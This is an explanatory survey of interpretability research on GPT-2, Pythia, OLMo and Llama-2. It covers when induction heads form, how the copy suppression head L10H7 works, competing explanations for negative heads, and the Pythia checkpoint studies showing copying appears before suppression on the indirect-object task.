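In language models, the timing turns out to follow a simple equation. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per weight update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. For each model they found the point where the highest prefix-matching score began its steep rise. After adding six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they had 35 models, to which they fitted:

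U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before the heads start to form. Multiplying by the B × C tokens in each update gives the number of training tokens:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the equation gives e^13.26 / (16^0.37 × 1,024^0.62) ≈ 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 updates. At 16,384 tokens per update, that is about 46 million tokens. The table compares such predictions with the results for the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues ran with three seeds each.

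| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 million |

With larger batches and longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Across all 35 models, predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. The individual predictions are rougher than that figure suggests, partly because Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 100 million tokens after the first 100 million.

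Model size made no detectable difference to when the heads formed once the equation included batch and context size (p = 0.97). Above 350 million parameters, the evidence comes from the Pythia models, which were all trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. These shared settings allow a clean comparison between sizes, but the results can't show whether the equation's two exponents also hold for large models trained with other settings. For Pythia's settings, the equation predicts that the heads form after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. OLMo's first public checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues think the heads had probably formed by then.

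The equation may also fail for long contexts. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of updates by about a third, but cut it by only a tenth. A longer context supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but it also puts more distracting tokens between the two occurrences of a pair. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the benefits level off while finding the earlier occurrence keeps getting harder. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slowed the heads' emergence in its setting. It also suggests that bursty data may help by bringing related items closer together, which shortens the context that matters.

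### How often and how reliably pairs must repeat

The equation gives the timing only for models that form induction heads, and some of Aoyama and colleagues' models formed none. In models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no head attended to the right token more than expected by chance. More than 95 per cent of passages this short contain no repeated pair.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of context size, they kept the context size fixed and selected passages with or without repeated pairs. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher, but had no significant effect on when it began to rise. When only 30 per cent of the passages contained a repeated pair, the heads didn't form.

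They then measured repetition in two ways. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.29. The second "the" is followed by "cat" again, but the second "cat" is followed by "ran" instead of "sat", so the reliability is 0.5.

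Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text with chosen values of both, based on the word-pair statistics of real text, and trained 60 models on it with a context of 64 tokens. The boundary between models with and without induction heads lay near:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to exceed about 0.37 when a tenth of the tokens are repeats, but 0.20 is enough when half are. Reliability matters more than frequency, which makes sense for a head that predicts the next token. No heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, however frequent the repeats were.

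The exact boundary does not carry over to ordinary text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of 0.30, yet models trained on this text with a 64-token context still formed induction heads. The artificial text had the same rates throughout the second half of every sequence, but real passages vary a great deal, and the most repetitive ones may supply most of the incentive. The experiment shows that too little repetition prevents the heads from forming, but it does not establish the threshold for natural language.

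Other properties of the data mattered mainly near the boundary. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the text also had word categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare. Aoyama and colleagues also generated text from a source in which each token was independent of the one before. Even with both repetition rates set to 0.9, prefix-matching scores stayed low, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour. Whether heads formed in that case therefore depends partly on the measure used.

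### What the architecture settles and what it leaves open

A model can have enough layers for the circuit and still not learn it. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained transformers to follow chains of pairs, such as A to B, B to C and C to D. When the training target contained only the end of a three-step chain, every model failed, including those with eight layers. When the target also contained the intermediate tokens, deeper models learned even longer chains. In a 24-layer model that Muşat followed through training, an induction head formed first and later heads built on it.

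Muşat also compared the circuits of three trained 12-layer models. In all three, the first relevant head linked the two tokens of each pair, as a previous-token head does, but the rest of the circuit differed between models. Standard attention may therefore leave few other ways to begin the search, though three models on one artificial task aren't enough to prove it.

The architecture determines whether training can produce induction heads. A standard transformer needs at least two layers, while one with smeared keys needs only one. If the architecture allows them, the loss and the repetition in the text determine whether strong induction heads form, and batch size and context size largely determine when. The reduction in loss is a good explanation for why models learn induction, but it doesn't explain which heads perform it or how many do. Some models replace their induction heads during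 training, so the heads that perform induction at the end may not be the ones that first learned it.

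## The copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small and three explanations of why it forms

L10H7, the GPT-2 Small head that helps the model complete "All's fair in love and" with "war", lowers the scores of tokens that have appeared earlier in the text, whereas induction heads raise them. It is a negative head, meaning it mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular next tokens. McDougall and colleagues worked out in unusual detail what L10H7 does and proposed three explanations of why such heads form, one of which traces them to a choice in GPT-2's architecture.

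### Three steps from "love" to "war"

McDougall and colleagues call the head's main behaviour copy suppression. In the example, it takes place at the final "and":

1. Earlier layers write a prediction of "love" into the residual stream.
2. L10H7 computes its query from this residual stream. The query matches the key at the position of the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's output-value part turns what it reads into a vector that points away from the unembedding vector for "love", which lowers that word's logit.

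An induction head searches for earlier copies of the current token, whereas L10H7 searches for the token that the model is about to predict.

To check how common this is, the researchers ran the model without the head on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. They estimated the earlier layers' predictions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if the same token from the context was among the top ten predictions before L10H7, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens it suppressed most. About 80 per cent of the sample qualified. In one case, a text about Adobe's users, the head suppressed "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess",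 where the next word was "passwords".

On average, the head reduces the loss only slightly. Most of the reduction comes from its direct effect, the part of its output that reaches the logits without passing through later layers. Removing the direct effect raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, from roughly 3.03. Removing the effects that pass through later layers raised it by about 0.002.

### Evidence from the weights

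The head's weights show the same behaviour without any text. One matrix describes what the head writes:

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

W_E contains the token embeddings, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and MLP₀ is the first feed-forward network. In GPT-2 Small, the output of MLP₀ seems to represent a token better than the token's embedding does. The resulting matrix has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column lists what the head would add to every logit if it attended only to that column's token. For example, the column for "love" might contain −3 for "love", −1 for "loved" and 0.2 for "war".

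If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the lowest in their columns. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the diagonal entry was one of the ten lowest, and for 98.86 per cent it was in the lowest 5 per cent. On real text, too, when the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 per cent of cases. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

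A second matrix describes where the head attends:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

Each row shows how strongly a prediction of one token matches every token the head might read. The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72 per cent of rows, so a predicted token, such as "love", nearly always matches an earlier copy of itself best. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embeddings and unembeddings, so this result could have meant only that the head matches similar vectors. But when McDougall and colleagues used the first MLP's representation of a token as both the query and the key, the diagonal entries ranked much lower.

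These tests use idealised inputs, and the real queries contain more. When the researchers recomputed the head's attention using only the part of the residual stream that predicts each token, they recovered 25 per cent of its effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61 per cent. The head evidently also responds to something besides the plain prediction, which the researchers could not identify.

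The head also suppresses related words. In 42 per cent of cases, the token it attended to was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In nine-tenths of those cases, the most suppressed token was a closely related word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this account explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the earlier layers predicted most strongly, and replaced the rest with an average. They then kept only the part of the remaining output that lowers the logit of the token being read.

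They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model normally gives token i a probability of pᵢ and gives it qᵢ after the ablation, the divergence is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The share of the head's effect explained is:

1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average divergence under the copy-suppression-preserving ablation, and D_MA is the average divergence when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect. For example, a D_MA of 0.100 and a D_CSPA of 0.0231 would give a share of 1 − 0.0231/0.100 = 0.769, which matches the actual result of 76.9 per cent. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1 per cent, and restricting only where it reads gave 95.2 per cent.

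The 76.9 per cent figure depends on the metric. Copy suppression explains 82 per cent of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45 per cent when measured by the absolute size of the change on each token. The head worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves, and those effects cancel in the average. L10H7 scored highest when the researchers applied the restrictions to other heads, but many others in the last three layers also scored above 50 per cent. A head with a different function would therefore not necessarily score close to zero, and 76.9 per cent is less impressive than it first appears.

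### Why some heads lower the right answer

Researchers observed L10H7 before they could explain it, while studying indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" and should continue with "John", the name that appears once. Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped GPT-2 Small's circuit for the task and found "name mover" heads that copy "John" to the output. They also found heads, including L10H7 and L11H10, that attend to "John" and lower its logit, which they called negative name movers. It was puzzling that training had produced heads that make the correct answer less likely.

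Copy suppression explains what L10H7 does on IOI sentences without reference to names or grammar. The name movers predict a word that is already in the context, so L10H7 suppresses it. This usually lowers the score of the right answer without changing which name wins. The head also suppresses the repeated word in "love and love", where doing so helps. IOI sentences are a narrow set in which the copied word is always correct, so studying them alone makes the head look harmful.

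McDougall and colleagues also tested this causally by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from other prompts. L10H7 then attended to the correct name only 0.08 more than to the other name, and L11H10 only 0.0006 more. The negative heads had been attending to the correct name because the name movers were predicting it.

The same account covers anti-induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues noticed while studying induction. On a sequence A B ... A, these heads attend to B and lower its logit. A copy suppression head would do the same if induction heads had already predicted B. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on anti-induction and on copy suppression in the IOI task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked first on each. But when they measured copy suppression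 on ordinary text instead of IOI, some heads did only one of the two, so the explanation may not fit every anti-induction head.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested a rival interpretation. Ortu and colleagues had given GPT-2 prompts that assert a falsehood, for example that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then ask for the language. The model gave the true answer more often when they strengthened the attention that L10H7 and L11H10 pay to the false one. Campregher and colleagues reproduced this result. Multiplying the attention by ten raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000, while moderate changes to randomly chosen heads had little effect.

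To test whether the heads suppress only falsehoods, Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the opening statement instead. Strengthening the same heads now made the model give fewer true answers, and the share fell below 70 per cent at a factor of ten. Three heads in Pythia-6.9B behaved similarly. This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying in general, because a head that suppressed only falsehoods would not have reduced the share of true answers.

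### What the 39 per cent share of self-repair means

In self-repair, later components make up for part of what an ablation removes. Backup heads are one source of self-repair, and copy suppression is another. If the name movers stop predicting "John", the negative heads have less to suppress, so "John" recovers some of its score.

McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name movers and compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). The share of self-repair due to component c is:

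(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

Suppose a negative head contributes −2 to the logit difference before the ablation and −0.5 afterwards. This increase of 1.5 is half of the self-repair if the changes in all later components add up to 3. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to the correct name once the name movers no longer predict it, and then raise its score.

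Ordinary training does not remove whole heads, which is one reason to doubt that negative heads form to protect the model from damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024) later gave others in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They removed individual heads from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on general text and found self-repair in all three families, but it was incomplete and varied a great deal from one token to the next. Layer normalisation alone might account for roughly 30 per cent of it, because removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that is left. This repair is a by-product of normalisation, and Rushing and Nanda think that other forms of self-repair may be by-products too.

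Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether the later heads respond to damage at all. They varied the strength of an upstream signal in steps instead of only deleting it, and modelled a later component's contribution as:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If "own" is 0 and γ is −2, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. An ablation study would count this change as a repair worth 2, although the component's rule has not changed. On the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fitted the equation, and all seven had a negative γ.

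For L10H7, this is consistent with copy suppression, in which the head suppresses a prediction only while that prediction is present. The 39 per cent therefore measures how much existing suppression disappears when the name movers are removed. It provides little evidence about why the suppression developed.

### Reducing overconfidence

One explanation of negative heads is that they lower the loss by reducing excessive confidence. Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens, and the one it favours is right nine times out of ten. If it gives that token a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.33. If it gives the token 0.99, its loss is slightly lower when the token is right but much higher when it is wrong, and the average rises to 0.47.

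McDougall and colleagues found some support for this in the finished model. Most heads make the output distribution more concentrated, but L10H7 spreads it out more than any other head, and the negative heads L11H10 and L8H10 also stand out. The researchers then compared the model's predicted probabilities with how often it was right and used the comparison to build an overconfidence score, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for one that is always certain.

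The copy suppression paper contradicts itself about how L10H7 affects the model's confidence. A figure caption in the appendix states that L10H7 decreases overconfidence while most other heads increase it. The appendix text states that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. If the head decreases overconfidence, removing it should make the model more overconfident. Both the 2023 preprint and the version published in 2024 contain this contradiction.

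The caption is more likely to be right. Both versions report that L10H7 spreads out the probabilities, so removing it should concentrate them. The researchers calculated the head's effect by measuring what changes when they remove it and then reversing the sign, and a sign error is easy to make at that step. Somebody should still rerun the measurement, because the calibration result is the main evidence specific to this explanation and would count against it if the text were right.

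Even if the caption is correct, the effect could be incidental, because any head that lowers a leading prediction tends to make the model less confident, regardless of why it formed. McDougall and colleagues propose looking at training checkpoints from when a negative head is forming and finding the sequences where it helps most. If the head forms to curb overconfidence, the model should have given the wrong token in those sequences a very high probability, in the range where further confidence brings almost no gain.

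### Suppressing naive copying

Another explanation is that negative heads correct excessive copying by earlier heads. Once a word such as "Adobe" appears in a text, it becomes more likely to appear again, so early heads can improve predictions on average by raising the scores of words already in the context. This also produces errors such as "love and love". A later head can then lower the copied word's score in those cases.

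This explanation fits the examples well, including the exceptions. One occurrence of "the" is almost no evidence about whether "the" will appear again, so there is little naive copying of function words to undo. But the other two explanations also predict weak suppression of function words. Function words have shorter unembedding vectors than average in GPT-2 Small, which may make the model less confident when predicting them and would also reduce the self-copying that tied embeddings cause.

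Naive copying may cause overconfidence, so the two explanations can both be true. They differ most clearly when the model is moderately confident. If earlier layers give a wrongly copied word a probability of 0.4, a head that corrects copying should still suppress it, but a head that only prevents near-certainty probably would not.

McDougall and colleagues suggest checking whether negative heads form at the same time as other heads start copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since found that copying heads in Pythia already hurt performance on IOI at an early checkpoint, when the later suppressing head is barely active.

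Neither explanation accounts for why the correction needs a head of its own. One possible reason is that several components add to the same prediction, and none of them has access to the final total. A later head can read the sum and respond to it. This would fit the iterative inference hypothesis, discussed by Rushing and Nanda, that each layer updates a draft answer in the residual stream to reduce the remaining error. They found a head in GPT-2 Medium that writes less when they add its own output to its input, as one would expect if the head stops once the error has been corrected. But they noticed that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, which fits the hypothesis less well.

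### Cancelling the self-copying of tied embeddings

The architectural explanation concerns the matrix that GPT-2 uses for both its embeddings and its unembeddings. Because of this tying, a token's embedding is also the vector that predicts the token. If no layer changed the residual stream, then at a position holding token t, the logit for token u would be:

logit(u) = e_t · e_u

The current token's own logit is e_t · e_t, the squared length of its vector. Suppose "and" has the embedding (2, 0) and "war" has (1, 1). At the word "and", the logit is 4 for another "and" and 2 for "war". Another token with a longer vector could have a higher logit, but when the vectors have similar lengths, the model starts out by predicting that the current word will repeat. Words seldom repeat immediately in English, and a negative head could cancel the prediction by attending to its own position and suppressing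 the token there.

This explanation combines architecture and incentive. Tying the embeddings creates the error, and removing it lowers the training loss. The architecture probably doesn't force the head to form, because other components could remove the error instead. McDougall and colleagues found that deleting the embedding from GPT-2 Small's residual stream just after the first MLP lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers therefore don't seem to need the embedding, so the first MLP could in principle remove it long before layer 10.

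The best-known examples of copy suppression also involve an error other than self-copying. At the end of "All's fair in love and", self-copying would predict "and", but L10H7 suppresses "love". In the Adobe example, too, it suppresses an earlier word instead of the current one. The head might still have begun by cancelling self-copying and taken on its present role later. McDougall and colleagues similarly suggest that the suppression of related words may have appeared only after the head had formed for some other reason. They propose testing models with tied embeddings early in training to see whether the tokens in a negative head usually attend to themselves.

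### Weaker suppression in Pythia and Llama-2

The Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so they do not start with this tendency to repeat the current word. In their 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues report copy suppression in Pythia too, though in a weaker form, so tied embeddings cannot be necessary for it. Tied embeddings may still strengthen it, since the strongest negative heads the researchers found were in GPT-2 Small and the Stanford retrainings of GPT-2, which all have tied embeddings.

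Copy suppression does not depend on dropout either, since it appears in Pythia, which EleutherAI trained without dropout. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, which could plausibly reward a model for having components that compensate when others are missing. The conclusion that dropout isn't necessary is also supported by an intervention in which Campregher and colleagues strengthened three heads in Pythia-6.9B, whereas the comparison in the preprint only measured what heads write.

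It is harder to say why suppression is weaker in Pythia. These models have neither tied embeddings nor dropout, so the lack of either could be responsible. Pythia was also trained on different text, and its attention heads and MLPs run in parallel within each layer instead of one after the other. Comparing the two families can rule out tied embeddings and dropout as requirements, but it can't measure how much either contributes.

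The published version adds two larger models, Llama-2 7B and 13B. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in both, but even the clearest ones, L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model, had much smaller direct effects than those in the smaller models. They suggest that models with more heads divide the suppression among more of them. For example, if GPT-2 Small lowers a logit by 2 with one head and a larger model does so with four heads contributing 0.5 each, the total suppression is the same, but each head in the larger model has a smaller direct effect.

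On IOI, the effects in Llama-2 were smaller still, and the heads did not divide into positive and negative groups. McDougall and colleagues think these models may solve the task differently. If no name mover predicts "John" directly, a copy suppression head has nothing to suppress, and a low score on IOI is weak evidence of what it does on other text.

Llama-2 also has untied embeddings, so its heads could be weaker either because tying strengthens copy suppression or because larger models distribute it. GPT-2 Medium is a useful comparison because it is larger than GPT-2 Small but still has tied embeddings. When the researchers repeated their test of where heads attend in GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out were among the three most negative on IOI. This shows that the motif survives a modest increase in size, but GPT-2 Medium is still far smaller than either Llama-2 model. To separate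 the effect of tying from that of size, researchers would have to train the same model with and without tied embeddings, keeping everything else fixed.

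## Copying appears before suppression in Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo training runs

If negative heads form to correct naive copying, copying should appear in training before them or at the same time. Dahiya and Blondin tracked the IOI task across Pythia's checkpoints and found an early stage in which copying already damages the models' answers, while the head that later counteracts it has almost no effect.

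### Accuracy drops below chance while the loss falls

The right answer to the IOI prompt "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" is "John", and a model that guessed would favour it over "Mary" half the time. Pythia 160M starts near that level, falls to 31.7 per cent of prompts right at step 2,000, and gets nearly all of them right by the end. The 410M model reaches its low point of 29.3 per cent at the same step, and the 1B model reaches its low point of 36.3 per cent at step 1,000. Training lasts 143,000 steps, each a weight update on about 2.1 million tokens, so the dip takes up only the first few per cent.

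Over the same period, the 160M model got better at predicting text in general. On a sample of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, its loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Because this loss is an average over many kinds of text, it can fall even when the model fails on one of them.

The dip changes which name the model gives a higher probability, but not what it would output. At the low point, the 160M model gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent. On 98.67 per cent of prompts, its top prediction is some other token.

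Dahiya and Blondin also tested nine reruns of the 160M model from PolyPythia, a collection of Pythia retrainings. Three reruns changed the random seed, three the order of the data and three the initial weights. Accuracy dipped in all nine, with lows between 14.7 and 36.3 per cent, averaging 27.7 per cent. The dip also appeared with new names and sentence templates. It therefore doesn't depend on one run or one set of prompts. But the reruns share an architecture and a body of text, so they can't show which of the two is responsible.

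*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that Pythia models seldom get worse at IOI once they begin to learn it. This is compatible with the dip if learning begins when the models recover from it.

The early model carries information about which name is a repeat. In *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the research, a probe detected the repetition with 99 per cent accuracy during the dip. But the same kind of probe reached about 89 per cent on an untrained network, so most of this score does not depend on training. Dahiya and Blondin later took the direction that such a probe reads and removed it from the model's representation of the second "Mary". The model's accuracy fell further, from 31.7 to as low as 23.0 per cent, so that direction did not cause the model to favour the wrong name.

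Something else at the second "Mary" was lowering the logit difference at its low point. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at that token, in layers 3 to 5, with its state from a prompt containing a third name, the logit difference rose by 0.953. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 4.123. Random vectors of the same length had nearly identical effects (+0.920 and −4.126), so the changes came from removing the original state, not from supplying a new name. The model evidently uses this state badly at first and well later, but the experiment does not identify which components use it.

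### Identifying the heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin found those components by replacing the output of one head at a time. They kept a head if replacing it made the correct name more probable and raised that name's logit relative to the repeated name and an unrelated third name. In the official 160M model, 21 of 144 heads passed. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and did not change the list after that. They measured the effects reported below on further prompts, because heads that look harmful on one set of prompts may do so partly by chance.

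The researchers next replaced the outputs of all the selected heads together. At the final token, they substituted each head's control mean, which is its average output over many prompts in which no name repeats. These prompts shared no names or templates with the test prompts. They used a mean because outputs from another prompt might carry another name and improve the result just by promoting it. The replacement raised the logit difference in all four models, which would not be expected if the heads were harmless.

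This shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy. If a head copies, its output should change with the name it attends to. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the heads' value vectors, which hold the content a head can move from a position. They replaced the value vectors at the first "Mary" with those from a prompt that had a different name there, and left the second "Mary" unchanged. The logit for "Mary" fell, and the logit for the substituted name rose by a similar amount.

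The table includes a separately trained 160M model that has a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip.

| Model at its low point | Selected heads | Change in logit difference with control means | Repeated name's logit after the source change | Substituted name's logit after the source change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, retrained | 12 | +0.180 | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| 160M, official | 21 | +0.804 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
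| 410M | 17 | +0.285 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1B | 22 | +0.381 | −0.364 | +0.417 |

The evidence is much stronger for the official 160M model than for the retrained one. Dahiya and Blondin compared the selected heads with 200 sets of other heads that had similar attention patterns and outputs. In the official model, replacing the selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.092 on these prompts, while replacing any of the 200 sets raised it by at most 0.056. In the retrained model, the selected heads raised it by 0.319 and the best of the other sets by 0.316. Copying by these heads also seems to be only part of the problem in the larger models. The wrong name leads by 0.702 at 410M and 0.543 at 1B, and replacing the heads recovers less than that, although the two measurements use different prompts.

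The model might also have favoured "Mary" because it noticed that the two mentions matched and boosted the name for that reason. Suppose that one mention raises the logit for "Mary" by 2 wherever it stands. Two mentions should then raise it by 4 if they simply add up, and by more than 4 if the match brings a bonus. Writing z₁₁ for the logit with both mentions, z₁₀ and z₀₁ for one mention and z₀₀ for none, the bonus is:

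I = z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁ + z₀₀

The interaction between two mentions of a name was negative in all four models, at −1.052 in the official 160M model, so two mentions promote the name by less than the sum of their separate effects. This fits a simple kind of copying in which names in the context become more likely and a second mention adds somewhat less than the first.

### Following the suppressing head back through training

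Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the head that helps the finished model most. They replaced each head's output with its average over the test prompts and picked the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. In the 160M model this was L8H9. Replacing its output lowered the difference by 2.66 and accuracy to 78 per cent, so the finished model can still do much of the task without it.

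They traced the same head back through earlier checkpoints. The second column below gives the share of its attention from the final token that goes to the second "Mary". The third shows how strongly its output points towards that name's unembedding vector. A negative number means that the head lowers the name's logit.

| Step | Attention to the second mention | Output towards the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
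| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head goes from nearly inactive to strongly active within 1,000 steps, just as accuracy recovers. In the 410M model, the corresponding head's attention to the second mention rises from 0.062 to 0.722 over the same 1,000 steps. For the 1B model, the researchers report this attention only at the low point (0.014) and at the end (0.527).

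The researchers examined the order in more detail in the retrained model, where they applied the same intervention to the copying heads and to 15 suppressing heads. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint compared, but the suppressing heads did not reliably help until step 6,000.

However, the way the heads were chosen makes this order more likely to appear. Dahiya and Blondin picked the copying heads because they did harm at the low point, and the suppressing heads because they helped at the end. Heads can change function between those two points. In the official 160M model, the copying heads eventually became helpful. Other heads could have suppressed the repeated name early on and then stopped, and a trace that starts from the finished model would miss them. Such heads can't have been strong enough to prevent the dip, but searching for suppressing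 heads at every checkpoint would show whether they existed.

### Moving the finished head into the early model

The timing also doesn't show whether the suppressing head caused the recovery. Training changes nearly all of the model's roughly 160 million weights between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so some other change could have improved the model's answers while L8H9 was developing. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's query, key, value and output weights, and the biases that belong only to it, into the same head of the early model at the low point. They left every other weight unchanged and ran the model normally.

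| Model | Logit difference at the low point | With the finished head | At the end of training | Share of the gap closed | Share closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

For the 160M model, the share of the gap closed is 35.3 per cent, calculated as (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753). Accuracy rose to 68.7 per cent in the 160M model, 89.3 per cent in the 410M model and 81.0 per cent in the 1B model.

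This is stronger evidence than timing because only one head differs between the two runs. The improvement must come from that head's weights acting on the input the early model supplies. The result also shows that the early model already provides much of the input the finished head needs.

Other researchers have used similar swaps. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, moved weights from fine-tuned models into pretrained ones. They point out that patching an activation also overwrites what earlier components contributed to it, so the experimenter can't tell whether a component computed something or merely passed it on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, also distinguish components that implement an ability from those that relay or amplify it. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) describes the reverse operation, resetting one layer of a trained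 network to its weights from an earlier checkpoint.

In the IOI case, inserting the finished head's output would also insert information that the finished model's earlier layers had computed. A transplanted head has to compute its output from the early model's own residual stream.

Multiplying the output of the early version of L8H9 by sixteen only moved the logit difference from −0.753 to −0.535, so the head was not already doing its later job too weakly. In the 410M model, also transplanting the finished weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent. Recovery therefore seems to involve both suppressing the wrong name and promoting the right one.

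The control with eight other heads is limited because the researchers drew them at random after excluding the twenty heads that contribute most directly to the correct name. The comparison shows that inserting weights from the end of training does not help in every head, but it leaves open whether another head's weights would help as much as the suppressing head's.

A transplant also cannot reproduce what happened in training, because the weights come from step 143,000 and the model recovered at about step 3,000, when the head was much less developed. Transplanting the head from step 3,000 would be a closer test of what caused the recovery. Even if the head caused it, that would not explain why the head formed. Training rewards a lower loss on the Pile, but Dahiya and Blondin report the transplant's effect only on IOI prompts. If the transplanted head also lowered the early model's loss on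 ordinary text, that would be direct evidence that training had an incentive to form it.

### GPT-2, OLMo and other tasks

Dahiya and Blondin ran the full set of experiments only on Pythia at 160M, 410M and 1B, and ran parts of it on other models. The table shows how much each task's score changed when they replaced the listed component or state, so a positive number means the original was hurting performance. The tasks are scored differently, so only the signs are comparable between them.

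| Model or task | What the researchers replaced | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, two Stanford runs | Output of the first MLP | +1.123 and +1.472 | −4.081 and −4.607 |
| GPT-2 Small, two Stanford runs | The later suppressing head | about −0.002 in both | −1.928 and −1.506 |
| OLMo-1B | State at the second mention | +0.045 | −5.137 |
| Greater-Than, three Pythia sizes | State at the starting year | +0.082 to +0.319 | −0.737 to −0.667 |
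| Factual recall | The later suppressing head | −0.029 and +0.044 | −1.330 |
| Subject-verb agreement | State at a distracting noun | +0.020 | +0.022 |

The GPT-2 runs come closest to a replication. At step 1,500, information about the repeated name was already hurting the model's performance, while the head that would later suppress the name had no measurable effect. The suppressing heads were L10H10 in one run and L10H7 in the other. L10H7 is also the number of a well-known head in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, presumably by coincidence. The researchers did not test for copying heads in these runs, so the harm could come from some other use of the repetition.

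The OLMo result is weaker. At the first public checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, accuracy was 43.7 per cent and the early effect was small, though its confidence interval excluded zero. The experiment shows that the role of the second mention reverses, but it doesn't show that copying precedes suppression, because it covered only two checkpoints and didn't test individual heads.

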